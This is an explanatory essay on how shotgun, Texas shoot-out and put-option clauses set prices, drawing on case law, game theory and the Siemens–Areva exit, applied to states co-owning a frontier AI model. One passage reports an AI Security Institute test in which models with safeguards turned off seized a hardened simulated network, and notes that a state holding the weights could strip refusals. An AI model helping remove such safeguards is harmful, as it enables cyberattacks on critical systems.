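# Why shotgun and buy-sell clauses fit poorly when states jointly own a frontier AI model

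## How buy-sell clauses work and what states would own in a joint AI model

A joint venture is a business that two or more owners run together under a contract. The contract sets what each owner contributes, how they vote, how they share the income, and often how they part. If two owners hold half each, neither can outvote the other, so a serious disagreement can stop the business. Lawyers therefore add a buy-sell clause, which sets terms for one owner to buy the other out and carry on alone. *Shoot-Out Clauses in Partnerships and Close Corporations* (Fleischer and Schneider, 2012) reports that these clauses are so common in Britain and America that a lawyer who fails to recommend one may look negligent.

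Several governments could jointly own a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, with each paying part of the cost and holding a veto. Suppose they disagree over a decision the project has to make, such as whether to train a stronger successor or whether their armed forces may use the present model, and their treaty contains a clause, borrowed from company law, that obliges one state to buy the other out. Whether that would work depends on how such clauses set a price and what exactly the buyer would acquire.

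A deadlock is a lasting disagreement between owners that their voting rules cannot resolve. Because a deadlock triggers the buy-out, drafters try to define it precisely. *To Shoot or not to Shoot* (Gardot, 2019), written by a senior lawyer at Airbus, recommends an objective test, such as the governing bodies failing to decide a matter for a set minimum period. It also recommends a backstop date, after which an open matter counts as a deadlock even if one owner denies it. Most drafters also want a delay before anyone can act. The model clause proposed in *Breaking Joint Venture Agreement Deadlocks* (Nadorff and McNeal, 2020) takes the owners through an expert's opinion, two periods of compulsory effort, an optional mediator and a last meeting before they bid. This takes about seven months if every period runs its full course.

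### The clauses, on a company worth 100

Suppose A and B each own half of a company worth 100. They deadlock, and A invokes a shotgun clause, which lawyers also call Russian roulette. A, the proposer, names a price for a half share. B, the responder, must either buy A's half or sell its own half to A at that price. When A names the price, it does not know whether it will buy or sell.

Suppose A and B each own half of a company worth 100, and A names a price at which B must either buy A's half or sell its own. If A names 40, B buys, and A loses 10 by selling a half worth 50 for 40. If A names 60, B sells, and A loses 10 by paying 60 for a half worth 50. At any price p, the responder ends up with p if it sells or 100 − p if it buys. It will choose the larger amount and leave the proposer the smaller. That smaller amount is largest when p is 50, so a self-interested proposer names the fair price.

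Children divide a cake by the same rule when one cuts and the other chooses. Fleischer and Schneider cite the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote in a 2002 decision that the risk of having to buy or to sell "keeps the first mover honest". The clause appeals to two owners who have stopped trusting each other because they need no outside valuer and no proof of good faith, though in practice owners seldom trigger it.

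In a Texas shoot-out, as Nadorff and McNeal define it, both owners give a referee a sealed bid for the other's half, and the higher bidder must buy at the price it offered. If A bids 52 and B bids 48, A pays 52. An owner who bids only 30 may have to sell its own half for 31, while one who bids too much wins the company at a loss. Bids therefore tend towards 50 again, but here both owners name a price, and neither has to go first. Some contracts use rounds of rising offers instead of a single sealed bid, and some let the bid closest to an independent valuation win.

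Writers disagree about what the names of these clauses mean. Many economists use "Texas shootout" for the shotgun clause, including John Turner, whom Fleischer and Schneider quote using it for a procedure with a proposer and a chooser. Gardot uses "Texas" for repeated offers and counter-offers, and "Mexican" for sealed bids. Nadorff and McNeal use "Mexican" for a different procedure, in which each owner submits a sealed bid stating the lowest price at which it would sell, and the higher bidder buys at the lower bid.

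A put option is the right to make the other owner buy one's share, and a call option is the right to make the other owner sell. The price may come from an independent expert or from a formula in the original contract, so the owners don't contest it. Suppose A and B each own half of a company that an expert values at 100. If A exercises a put, B has to buy A's half for 50. If A exercises a call, B has to sell its half for 50. The option holder decides who leaves, and the other owner has no choice. Formulas tend to become outdated as the company's value changes. If the contract set a call price of 30 when the company was worth 60, A can still buy B's half for 30 after the company has grown to 100 and that half is worth 50.

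Drafters have added corrections to these basic forms. One, which Gardot calls a "share the wealth" provision, gives the departed owner part of the gain if the buyer soon resells at a profit. If A buys B out for 50 and sells the whole company for 140 a few months later, B's former half has sold for 70, and B can claim the difference of 20. Another correction discourages owners from starting the procedure. An expert sets the fair value, and the owner who did not start it may buy at a discount of, say, 20 per cent or sell at the same premium. If the company is worth 100, and each half 50, the owner who starts the procedure loses 10 either way.

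All of these procedures suit two owners, or several who form two camps with shared interests within each. With three or more separate owners, they become much more complicated, as Fleischer and Schneider note, and the contract also needs a rule for distributing a departing owner's shares. A project of five or ten states would face these problems from the start.

### What a joint AI project owns

Whoever buys a share in an ordinary company gets a claim on everything the company has. An AI project holds at least five kinds of things, and each kind is affected differently when its owners separate.

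| Part | What it is | Can the owners divide it? | Can they copy it? | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training that make up the model | No: half the numbers do not make half a model | Yes, exactly and very cheaply | Wherever there is a copy |
| Compute | The chips and data centres that train and run models | Yes, but half the chips may be too few to train the next model | No | Mostly in the host country |
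| Training code and data | What a team needs to train the model again | Not usefully | Yes | Wherever there is a copy, unless the law ties some data to one country |
| Staff know-how | What engineers have learned about making training succeed | Only as people go their separate ways | Partly, by teaching | With the staff |
| Right to income | A claim on fees and other earnings | Yes, into any fractions | No | In no particular place |

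Only the right to income behaves like the shares in the 100-unit example. Compute can change owner without moving. If the data centre is in A's territory and B buys A out, B owns a building that depends on A's electricity, police and export rules. A seller can hand over a perfect copy of the weights and keep another. Know-how does not transfer with the sale, so if B's engineers helped train the model, B keeps what they learned whether it buys or sells.

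Business joint ventures have a milder form of this problem. Gardot warns that when one owner leaves, the licences it granted may lapse and the staff it lent may be hard to replace. The remaining owner can then pay the full price for a business that no longer runs. The seller's advantage is greater among states, because what it takes away or keeps may be what matters most.

A frontier model can be dangerous as well as valuable. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the American company OpenAI rated its general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity under its own risk framework. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only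 the goal. OpenAI still planned to release Astra, but at first opened its advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. The company also lists encrypting checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, among the steps it took to secure its development work.

That was the maker's judgement of its own product. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, reported an outside test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The testers built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful run at $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. It also lists three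 reasons for caution: no human defenders were watching the network, some standard Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended.

The testers had also switched off the models' safeguards. This makes the result less relevant to a member of the public but more relevant to a state that owns the weights, because OpenAI can refuse a request or close an account only while it runs the model. A government with its own copy and enough compute can remove the refusals. Companies already choose their customers with this in mind. According to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, OpenAI released a variant of Astra for security work in November that is open only to approved users, and organisations have to prove their identity and accept limits on third-party access.

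### What the clauses take for granted

The fair price of 50 came out of an example with a good deal built into it. Six conditions were at work:

- the owners have comparable means;
- they know what the asset is worth;
- each of them is acceptable to all as a buyer;
- the sale really transfers the asset;
- the sale does not harm the party that sells;
- a court can enforce the result.

The American Bar Association's commentary on its 2008 model agreement, summarised by Fleischer and Schneider, cautions that the buy-sell procedure assumes that all members have the information, capital, ability and inclination to bid.

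The two owners need comparable means because the responder's threat to buy has to be credible. If B can raise only 20 in the time available, A can safely name a price of 30, and B has to sell its half for 30 even though it is worth 50. Contracts often give the responder 30 to 60 days to find the money. A government may need its parliament to approve the funds, and few parliaments approve a purchase of this size in two months.

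The example assumed that A and B valued the company equally. Suppose instead that it is worth 120 to A and 100 to B, but A wrongly believes it is worth only 80 to B. A names a price of 45 for a half share, expecting B to sell. Selling would give B 45, while buying would leave it with 55 (the company's value of 100 minus the 45 it pays), so B buys. A has received 45 for a half that was worth 60 to it, and the company has gone to the owner who values it less. An owner who does not run the business day to day is more likely to make this mistake. In a joint AI project, that would be any state without engineers working on site.

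Two private partners can usually, but not always, assume that either would be an acceptable buyer. Gardot points out that a government may veto a foreign partner's takeover in sensitive sectors, and that France extended its review at the end of 2018 to semiconductors and, where national security is at stake, to artificial intelligence. For a dangerous model, the buyer would have to be a cleared buyer, meaning one that the other states' security authorities trust to hold such technology. If only A would be cleared, B's right to buy is worthless, and A can safely name a low price, just as it could if B had no money.

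A buyout doesn't fully transfer the model if the seller keeps a copy. Suppose the model is worth 100 to the buyer, and the departing state keeps a working copy of the weights that is worth 30 to it and doesn't reduce the model's value to the buyer. At a price of 50, the seller ends with 80 and the buyer with 50, so both owners would rather sell. The price that leaves them equally well off falls to 35. Without a way to tell whether the seller has kept a copy, nobody can know which price is fair.

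Harm to the seller is the condition that differs most from ordinary business. A partner who sells a hotel rarely minds who runs it afterwards, but a state that sells its half of a powerful cyber weapon has to live beside the state that now holds all of it. Economists call such an effect of one party's ownership on another an externality. Suppose sole ownership is worth 100 to each state, and each suffers a harm of 30 if the other becomes sole owner. If A names a price p, B gets p − 30 by selling and 100 − p by buying, and these are equal at a price of 65. A's best move is to name 65, and each side ends with 35. The clause still splits the value evenly, but the total is 70 rather than 100 because either sale causes the harm. With a harm of h on each side, both end with 50 − h/2. Once h passes 100, both end below zero, and neither state would gain by invoking the clause unless the deadlock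 itself left it even worse off.

Buy-sell clauses work only if they can be enforced, which company lawyers can usually take for granted. Fleischer and Schneider find that courts in Vienna and Paris are willing to uphold these clauses and that American courts presume them fair. A losing partner who refuses to sign over the shares can expect a judge to order it. States can agree to international arbitration, and often do, but no bailiff can enter a data centre if the host government objects.

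## Two partners in a private company: how the clause performs on its home ground

Lawyers mostly write buy-sell clauses for private companies with few owners, no outside market for the shares and a court that will enforce the contract. States would rarely have all three, so they could hope for little better than what ordinary business partners get. Even between business partners the clause has problems, mostly because one partner knows things the other doesn't.

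### A half share at minus $79,064

Four investors founded Omnibus Financial Group, a limited liability company, in 1996. By the middle of 1997 only John Valinote and Stephen Ballis remained, with half each. According to Judge Frank Easterbrook's opinion for the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit in *John F. Valinote v. Stephen R. Ballis* (2002), Valinote stopped taking part in management in 1999 and asked Ballis for an "exit strategy" early in 2000. Ballis responded by invoking the company's shotgun clause, which *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009) reprints. Any member unwilling to carry on with another could state the value of a 1 per cent interest, and the other then had 30 days to buy or sell at that value.

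Ballis put the value at minus $1,581.29 for each 1 per cent, or about minus $79,064 for half the company. At a negative price, the seller pays the buyer to take the share. Omnibus owed Valinote exactly that sum for an earlier loan, so when Valinote chose to sell in March 2000, no money changed hands. He could have taken Ballis's half on the same terms. Because he didn't, Easterbrook inferred that Valinote thought the company was worth even less than Ballis had said.

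The two men completed the sale without going to court, but a lawsuit followed after Omnibus defaulted on a $200,000 bank debt in December 2000. Both men had personally guaranteed the debt, the bank collected, and Valinote demanded that Ballis reimburse him for his $100,000 share. He argued that a procedure for leaving a company has to end the departing owner's financial ties to it. Otherwise, he said, a firm that was sound when he left could fail under the remaining owner's management and leave him liable. He also argued that a share in a limited liability company can't be worth less than nothing, so the negative price must have included a promise by Ballis to cover the guarantees.

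Easterbrook saw "some force" in this but ruled against him. The operating agreement barred claims by one member against another unless it specifically allowed them, and it did not transfer a seller's guarantee to the buyer. Easterbrook instead explained the negative price as compensation to Ballis for losing Valinote's help, since the agreement made current members share the cost of each other's guarantees and Valinote was leaving. If Valinote thought Ballis had asked too much, he could have bought at the same figure. He could also have paid the bank to release him or Ballis to take over the guarantee. With so few people involved, Easterbrook thought, such a deal would have cost little to negotiate.

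The clause settled who owned Omnibus, and at what price, within a few months at most, but it left a liability that the two men had not dealt with in their contract. A state that sold its share of a joint AI project could end up in Valinote's position if the founding treaty made every member answer for damage the model causes. It would then be liable for the results of decisions on which it no longer had a vote.

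### How far the price strays from fair

The shotgun clause produced a fair price of 50 in the simplest case because the company was worth the same to both owners and both knew it. In 1992 the economist Preston McAfee analysed owners who value the company differently and keep their figures to themselves. Suppose the whole company is worth v to A and w to B. A doesn't know w and thinks any figure between 0 and 1 equally likely. If A names a price p for a half share, B gets p by selling and w − p by buying, so B sells whenever w is below 2p. From A's point of view the chance of that is 2p. A ends with v − p if B sells and with p if B buys. On average A can therefore expect

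2p(v − p) + (1 − 2p)p = (1 + 2v)p − 4p².

This sum changes at a rate of 1 + 2v − 8p as the price rises, so A's best price is p = (1 + 2v)/8, where that rate is zero.

If A values the company at v = 0.8, half of that is 0.4, but A does best by naming 0.325. A expects to be the buyer, because B probably values the company less, and so wants a lower price. Suppose B values the company at 0.7. At a price of 0.4, B would sell. At 0.325, B gets 0.375 by buying and 0.325 by selling, so B buys, and the company goes to the owner who values it less. A's low price has this effect whenever B's valuation lies between 0.65 and 0.8. An owner with a low valuation names too high a price. If v = 0.2, A expects to be the seller and names 0.175 instead of 0.1, so a partner who values the company at 0.3 sells to A despite valuing it more. Only an owner whose valuation is 0.5, the middle of the range, names half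 of it.

The resulting loss is small in the same uniform example, as Van Essen and Wooders (2024) calculate in *Symmetric Divide-and-Choose*. If the company always went to the owner who valued it more, its expected value would rise from 1/2 under joint ownership to 2/3. The shotgun clause loses 6.25 per cent of that gain. It picks the wrong owner about one time in eight, but mostly when the two valuations are close, and it never gives the company to an owner whose valuation is more than 0.25 below the other's.

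McAfee's second finding, that the proposer does worse than the responder, has larger consequences. The following figures come from the same example.

| Own valuation of the company | Price named as proposer | Expected result as proposer | Expected result as responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.1225 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 0.4225 | 0.55 |

Every owner would rather respond than propose, because the proposer's price reveals its valuation and the responder sees that price before deciding. Averaged over all valuations, a proposer can expect a payoff of 0.271 and a responder 0.385. Since the owner who invokes the clause usually has to name the price, both have reason to wait for the other to invoke it first. Van Essen and Wooders cite a 2022 laboratory experiment by Brown and Van Essen in which subjects accepted significant waiting costs to avoid proposing.

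As a remedy, De Frutos and Kittsteiner suggested in 2008 that the partners bargain over who proposes. In the version Van Essen and Wooders describe, a price rises on a clock until one partner drops out. That partner becomes the proposer and receives the amount shown at that point. The ordinary shotgun procedure follows, and if both partners play their best strategies, the company always goes to the one who values it more.

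The table helps explain why this works. Avoiding the proposer's role is worth 0.0625 to an owner in the middle and 0.1275 to one at 0.2 or 0.8, so the owner nearer the middle drops out first and becomes the proposer. It then knows that the other owner's valuation is further from the middle and equally likely to be above or below its own. Because it is as likely to sell as to buy, it gains nothing by distorting the price in either direction.

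Van Essen and Wooders offer a simpler repair. Both owners write down a price, and then a coin toss decides whose price counts. The other owner buys at that price if its own figure is higher and sells if its own figure is lower. With the same uniform valuations, an owner who values the company at x writes x/3 + 1/12. An owner at 0.8 writes 0.35 and an owner at 0.7 writes 0.317, so the owner at 0.8 ends up with the company however the coin lands. The toss has to come after the prices are written, because the distortion returns if the owners know their roles beforehand. Neither repair needs a judge or a valuer, so a treaty could include either as easily as a company contract could.

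All of this assumes that A can assign probabilities to B's valuation. Governments may be unable to do this when guessing what a frontier AI model is worth to a rival. In *The Texas Shoot-Out under Knightian Uncertainty*, Bauch and Riedel (2022) study the shotgun clause (the "Texas shoot-out") under Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities themselves are unknown. In their model, the proposer starts from one estimate of how the responder's valuation is distributed, considers every distribution within a certain distance of it, and plans for the worst one.

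Such a proposer often names a price of exactly half its own valuation, because it then gets the same amount whether the responder buys or sells, and no mistaken belief can hurt it. In the uniform example, suppose the proposer allows for the distribution being off by up to 0.2 in either direction. It then names half its valuation whenever that valuation is between 0.3 and 0.7. A proposer who values the company at 0.8 names 0.375 instead of 0.325, so a partner who values it at 0.7 now sells, and the company stays with the partner who values it more. If the proposer allows for an error of 0.5 or more, it names half its valuation, whatever that valuation is.

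The same uncertainty makes owners less willing to trigger the clause. A proposer who protects itself this way can count on only half its own valuation, while a responder always expects at least as much. Bauch and Riedel think this is why the clause is known as a deterrent, which owners leave alone unless they have a serious grievance. They concede that planning for the worst case is a strong form of caution. Governments that cautious would rarely name a price, but it would be fair when they did.

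### The partner who knows more

In McAfee's model, the owners have different uses for the company, and neither could learn anything about its worth from the other. But in many partnerships the company is worth the same to both partners, and one knows the figure better. Ballis was still running Omnibus when he set the price, while Valinote had been out of its management since 1999.

Brooks and colleagues wanted to know why owners who have shotgun clauses hardly use them. An American association of real estate investment trusts had surveyed its members. All 33 that replied had such clauses in their contracts, and 82 per cent said that partners rarely or never used them. The survey doesn't show whether deadlocks were rare or whether owners had found another way out, as the Danish brewer Carlsberg did. Carlsberg and the British company Scottish & Newcastle jointly owned Baltic Beverages Holding,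 a brewing business in Russia, under a contract with a shotgun clause. When Carlsberg wanted the whole business, it joined with Heineken to bid for Scottish & Newcastle instead of naming a price under the clause. The chairman of the joint business said that Carlsberg hoped to get it "on the cheap". Scottish & Newcastle took the matter to arbitration in Stockholm, but accepted the takeover in April 2008, before the tribunal was due to decide.

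Brooks and colleagues use an example to explain why owners are reluctant to invoke the clause. Suppose a company is worth nothing while its two owners are deadlocked and 2 once either owns all of it. If A invokes the shotgun clause, the best price it can name for a half is 1, and each owner ends with 1. If A instead makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a penny for B's half, B does better by accepting than by staying in a worthless company, and A keeps almost everything. A gives up that advantage if it lets B choose whether to buy or sell. The argument assumes the deadlock continues if B refuses, because B accepts so little only to escape it.

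In their full model, one owner knows the company's value, x, which lies between 0 and 1, while the other knows only how likely each value is. Sole ownership adds an amount a to the value, whoever the owner is. A coin toss decides which owner makes a single offer, which can be to buy, to sell or a shotgun offer. If the uninformed owner wins the toss, it never chooses the shotgun, because the informed owner would buy whenever the company was worth more than the price implied and sell whenever it was worth less, leaving the uninformed owner worse off either way.

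An informed owner who wins the toss uses the shotgun only when the company's value, x, is neither very high nor very low. It does better with an offer to sell when x is low and an offer to buy when x is high. The uninformed owner refuses some of these offers to buy or sell, since otherwise the informed owner could misstate the value without losing anything by it. With equal shares and a gain of 0.1 from ending the deadlock, the formulas imply that the informed owner makes a shotgun offer when x is between about 0.14 and 0.86. The range shrinks as the gain grows and disappears above a gain of about 0.36. An owner therefore has least reason to invoke the clause when the deadlock costs most, because the threat of prolonging it is strongest then.

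The researchers tested this on 116 students at the University of Alberta in twelve sessions. Each pair jointly owned a company worth 150 with probability three quarters and 400 with probability one quarter. Sole ownership added 100 to its value. One player made a single offer, choosing from six prices. The other accepted or refused it or, if it was a shotgun offer, chose whether to buy or sell. Each student played sixteen paid rounds with changing partners. The table gives the share of offers that were shotgun offers and the share of pairs that stayed in joint ownership and so lost the extra 100.

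| Who knew the value | Shotgun offers, value 150 | Still joint owners, value 150 | Shotgun offers, value 400 | Still joint owners, value 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | 6% | 14% | 9% | 16% |
| Only the player receiving the offer | 16% | 24% | 16% | 51% |
| Only the player making the offer | 38% | 26% | 28% | 39% |

In theory, nobody should have made a shotgun offer in this simplified game. Most players didn't, but informed players made far more offers than the theory predicts. The worst result came when an uninformed player made the offer and the company was worth 400. The most common offer from uninformed players was to buy the other half for 105, and an informed partner, who could keep 200 by doing nothing, always refused it. Even when both players knew the value, 15 per cent of pairs failed to agree. The researchers suspect some players refused offers they found unfair, though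 accepting would have paid more. Students bargaining over small sums are weak evidence about governments, but governments are probably no more willing to accept offers they find insulting.

### When the informed partner has to name the price

Landeo and Spier later studied what happens when the owners can use only the shotgun clause. *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* (2013) compares a proposer who knows the company's value with one who doesn't. Suppose the company is worth between 400 and 1,000, with every figure equally likely, and ending the deadlock adds 200. An informed proposer names a price of half the true total. It has no reason to misstate the figure, because in equilibrium the uninformed responder is as likely to buy as to sell. Each owner can expect 450. An uninformed proposer can only name half the average total, which is 450. The informed owner then buys if half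 the true total is higher than that and sells if it is lower. On average, the informed owner ends with 525 and the uninformed owner with 375.

Most contracts don't specify who has to go first, so the informed and uninformed owners each wait for the other to make an offer. If ending the deadlock would gain little (less than 150 in this example), the uninformed owner prefers to stay deadlocked, and the informed owner makes the offer. With larger gains, there are several possible outcomes. In one of them, the uninformed owner makes an offer only some of the time, and the informed owner makes one only when the company's value is close to the average. The predicted chance that neither makes an offer in that outcome is 12 per cent.

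Thirty-six students played this game, half with the informed player assigned to propose and half with no assigned proposer. Without an assigned proposer, 24 per cent of pairs stayed deadlocked, twice the predicted rate. Among the pairs that separated, 10 per cent split the total equally, compared with 28 per cent when the informed player had to propose. The uninformed player's average payoff was 389 without an assigned proposer and 453 with one. The informed player's payoff, reported in an earlier draft by Landeo and Spier, was 445 without an assigned proposer and 410 with one.

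Each arrangement had only one session of 18 people, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups. Even with an informed proposer, nearly three quarters of the pairs did not reach an equal split, and the proposers' prices were furthest from the fair price when the company was worth a lot. The results still suggest that the choice of proposer matters to the partner who knows less.

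Courts in Canada had reached a similar rule on their own. In the B.C. Supreme Court's *Kinzie v. The Dells Holdings Ltd* (2010), two groups with equal votes in a family company couldn't agree whether to keep its land or sell to a developer. As an alternative to winding the company up, one group asked the judge to order the other to sell its shares. In a passage that Landeo and Spier quote, the judge said that the court must choose who makes the first offer in a shotgun sale, and that the choice normally falls on "the party who is in the best position to assess the value". In the same court's *Emadi v. Soleymani* (2025), both partners in VanEx asked for a shotgun sale. The judge ordered one, told the petitioner to make the first offer, and specified a sale of one partner's shares rather than of separate bundles of the company's assets.

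American judges have rarely ordered an owner to make a shotgun offer. The blog New York Business Divorce describes an exception, *Fulk v. Washington Service Associates*, a June 2002 decision in which the Delaware Court of Chancery compelled one of a company's two owners to make such an offer. In an interview on the same blog, Landeo explains why a judge may be better placed than the contract's drafters to choose who makes the offer. Partners can't foresee when they sign who will be running the business years later, but a judge can see this once they deadlock.

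The drafters of a treaty would have the same difficulty, without a judge to fall back on. They could let arbitrators choose which state proposes, or include a rule that the state hosting the engineers and data centres always does. But the host would probably also be the state most able to run the model alone, and that changes the result.

Brooks and colleagues examine a partner who is both better informed and more capable. Suppose a company is worth 100 under joint ownership or to B alone, but 140 to A alone. A can name a price of 50 for a half share. B then gets 50 whether it buys or sells, the same as its share was worth before. If B sells, A gets the whole gain of 40. If B buys, as it sometimes will, there is no gain. In this case the informed partner willingly invokes the clause, while the uninformed partner would do better by making a simple offer to sell. Making the better-informed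 owner propose therefore protects the other only when both could run the business about equally well. A state without enough chips to run a frontier model is in B's position or a worse one, since the model may be worth much less than 100 to it alone.

### What the clause does well

None of this shows that business partners would be better off without a shotgun clause. An owner who has the money to buy, and nothing to fear from the other's sole ownership, can guarantee itself at least half of what it thinks the company is worth, without having to trust the other owner. If it proposes, it can name half its valuation as the price and end with exactly that amount. If it responds, it can choose whichever option is worth more to it, and one of them is always worth at least half its valuation. The distortion McAfee found arises because proposers try to do better than this.

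Compulsory shotgun sales also did better in the laboratory than theory predicted. Brooks and colleagues cite an experiment by Kittsteiner, Ockenfels and Trhal in which players with private valuations had to use either a shotgun procedure or a sealed-bid auction, and both were efficient.

The clause is also useful when nobody invokes it. Spier argues in the New York Business Divorce interview that it frames the negotiations owners hold instead. An owner who asks for far too much knows that the other can turn to a procedure that divides the company fairly. Bauch and Riedel similarly argue that both partners have a reason to make up after small quarrels, because neither can be sure what the clause would cost. A joint AI project could benefit from that kind of pressure, because its members would disagree about many things that aren't worth a separation.

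Speed is the clause's most obvious advantage, since the owners need no outside buyer and usually no judge. In Omnibus's case, Valinote asked for a way out early in 2000 and had sold by March. Speed also matters because the company's value can change while the offer price stays fixed, as happened in a Canadian dispute. The law firm Osler's *Give it your best shot gun* recounts how a group of shareholders made a shotgun offer to another shareholder, Blackmore, shortly before the pandemic closed the courts of British Columbia in March 2020. Blackmore had asked a court to suspend the time limit until it received certain financial information. JD Supra's *British Columbia Court of Appeal Says Shotgun Offer Can’t Be Revoked* explains that the two sides agreed to wait for the hearing, which the pandemic delayed. Meanwhile the company's value rose. About four months after making the offer, the proposers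 tried to withdraw it, and a month later Blackmore chose to buy at the old price. The first judge allowed the withdrawal, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision and held the proposers to their offer.

There is a clear reason to hold the proposer to its price, but doing so puts it at a disadvantage if the company's value changes before the other partner answers. Suppose A and B each own half of a company worth 100, and A names 50 for a half share. If the company rises to 140 before B has to answer, B buys and ends with 90, while A gets 50. If it falls to 60, B sells for 50, and A is left with a company worth 60 after paying 50, a net 10. B gains from a change in either direction, so it has a strong reason to take as long as it can. The value of a frontier AI model could change by that much within months, as competitors release better ones or testers find new dangers in it. A treaty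 that gave parliaments a long time to approve the purchase would give the responding state a valuable option at the proposer's expense.

Brooks and colleagues conclude that owners with similar abilities and financial resources should consider making the shotgun compulsory in a deadlock. If owners can't make simple offers and wait, neither can use the threat of further deadlock to get a better deal. The researchers advise caution when one owner has much more money than the other.

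## Siemens leaves Areva's nuclear venture: setting the price, and what the seller still knows

An owner without the money to make a shotgun clause work can still leave through a put option. The German engineering group Siemens had the right to sell its shares in their joint nuclear venture to the French company Areva at a price set by an outside expert, and it exercised that right in 2009. Areva bought the shares, but setting the price took two years, and the dispute over what Siemens could do after leaving lasted until 2012.

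### From notice to award

In 2001 Siemens and Areva's predecessor, Framatome, merged their nuclear power plant businesses into a joint venture called Areva NP. Siemens held 34 per cent and Areva 66 per cent, and Areva managed the staff. On 27 January 2009 Siemens announced that it was leaving because its role as a minority shareholder, it said, considerably limited its freedom to act within the venture. Areva confirmed that under the shareholders' agreement of 30 January 2001, the notice would take effect on 30 January 2012.

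Siemens found a new partner within five weeks. On 3 March it signed a memorandum with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, for a joint venture to develop Russian reactors and to sell and build new plants. *Rosatom and Siemens sign Memorandum of Understanding* (Siemens and Rosatom, 2009) says the new business might also cover everything from making fuel to decommissioning. But Siemens still owned 34 per cent of Areva NP, and it had promised not to compete with Areva NP during that venture's life or for 8 to 11 years after giving up joint control. World Nuclear News' *Siemens teams up with Russia's Rosatom* (2009) reported that Areva called the memorandum a violation of their agreement.

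On 14 April Areva took the dispute to arbitration at the International Chamber of Commerce. According to a Siemens statement published by Nuclear Engineering International, Areva wanted the arbitrators to order an end to the Rosatom talks, find Siemens in material breach, and lower the price of the stake.

The two companies also had to agree on the value of the stake, but had failed to by October 2009. The French site Enerzine reported that an expert from the accountants' body for England and Wales would set the value instead. Areva argued that Siemens's breach justified a discount. The length of the non-compete clause also affected the price, since a business is worth more to a buyer if the seller must stay out of its market for longer.

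The expert's report of 15 March 2011 put the fair market value of the 34 per cent at €1.62 billion as of the first quarter of 2009, according to Areva (2011). Areva paid in full that month and Siemens handed over the shares. Siemens (2011) warned its investors that the arbitrators could still raise or cut the payment by up to 40 per cent, so the final price could have been between about €0.97 billion and €2.27 billion.

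On 19 May the tribunal ordered Siemens to pay Areva €648 million plus interest. Siemens (2011) said the tribunal had found that the company "had not fully met its contractual obligations". Areva (2011) described the sum, which is 40 per cent of €1.62 billion, as the full amount that the 2001 agreement set for a breach. Siemens kept €972 million before interest. The law firm Bär & Karrer (2013), which represented Areva, reports that the tribunal accepted Areva's claim that the Rosatom talks broke the non-compete clause. The tribunal also shortened that clause to four years, ending on 25 September 2013.

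Siemens never went ahead with the Russian venture. The Moscow Times' *Siemens has eye on Rosatom* reported that the talks were already on hold in April 2011. The day after the award, Siemens promised to review the plan in light of the ruling and "events in Japan", according to The Financial Express' *Siemens to review mooted project with Rosatom* (2011). A tsunami had wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant that March. In September, Siemens' chief executive, Peter Löscher, told Der Spiegel that the company would stop building nuclear power stations and cancel the venture. Eco-Business' *Siemens to drop Rosatom deal in nuclear exit* attributes this to the German government's decision to give up nuclear power. The arbitration may have delayed Siemens, but this case doesn't show whether the clause would have stopped it.

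### A price two years old

Areva paid the 2009 value for its partner's shares within weeks of the Fukushima disaster. The economist Bruce Lyons (2012) wrote that the tsunami had fundamentally changed the medium-term prospects for nuclear power. If Areva NP lost value as a result, Areva bore the whole loss. The 40 per cent it recovered was a penalty for the Rosatom talks, unrelated to the market.

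Fixing the price at the date of the notice still made sense, because Areva ran the business during the valuation. If the price had depended on the value at the date of payment, Areva could have lowered it by postponing orders or managing badly, and Siemens could have done little to stop it. Reactors also take many years to plan and build, so a two-year-old valuation is usually less of a problem than it was in March 2011.

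Frontier AI models become outdated much faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead then changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the middle of 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. The longest lead since GPT-4's was that of OpenAI's o1, which lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At seven weeks per leader, the lead would have changed hands about fifteen times between Siemens's notice and the expert's report.

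A model that loses first place doesn't immediately lose most of its value. The Decoder reports that the gaps between successive leaders have shrunk. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, while Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and was ahead on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But small gaps add up, and Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when o1-mini scored about 137. A buyer who agreed on a price for o1-mini then and completed the purchase two years later would have received a model about 29 points behind the best.

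By then the buyer would also have free alternatives. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity the gap is six to seven months. If these gaps last, a state that pays for a two-year-old model will get something weaker than it could download for free.

The value of an AI project may also rise while the valuer works, for example if the project trains a stronger successor. Suppose A and B each own half of a project worth 100 when A exercises its put option. B pays two years later, but the price is based on the project's value on the day A gave notice, so A gets 50. If competitors have overtaken the model and the whole project is now worth 20, B has paid 50 for a half worth 10. If instead the project has trained a much better model and is now worth 300, B has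 paid 50 for a half worth 150, and A has missed out on 100 by selling when it did.

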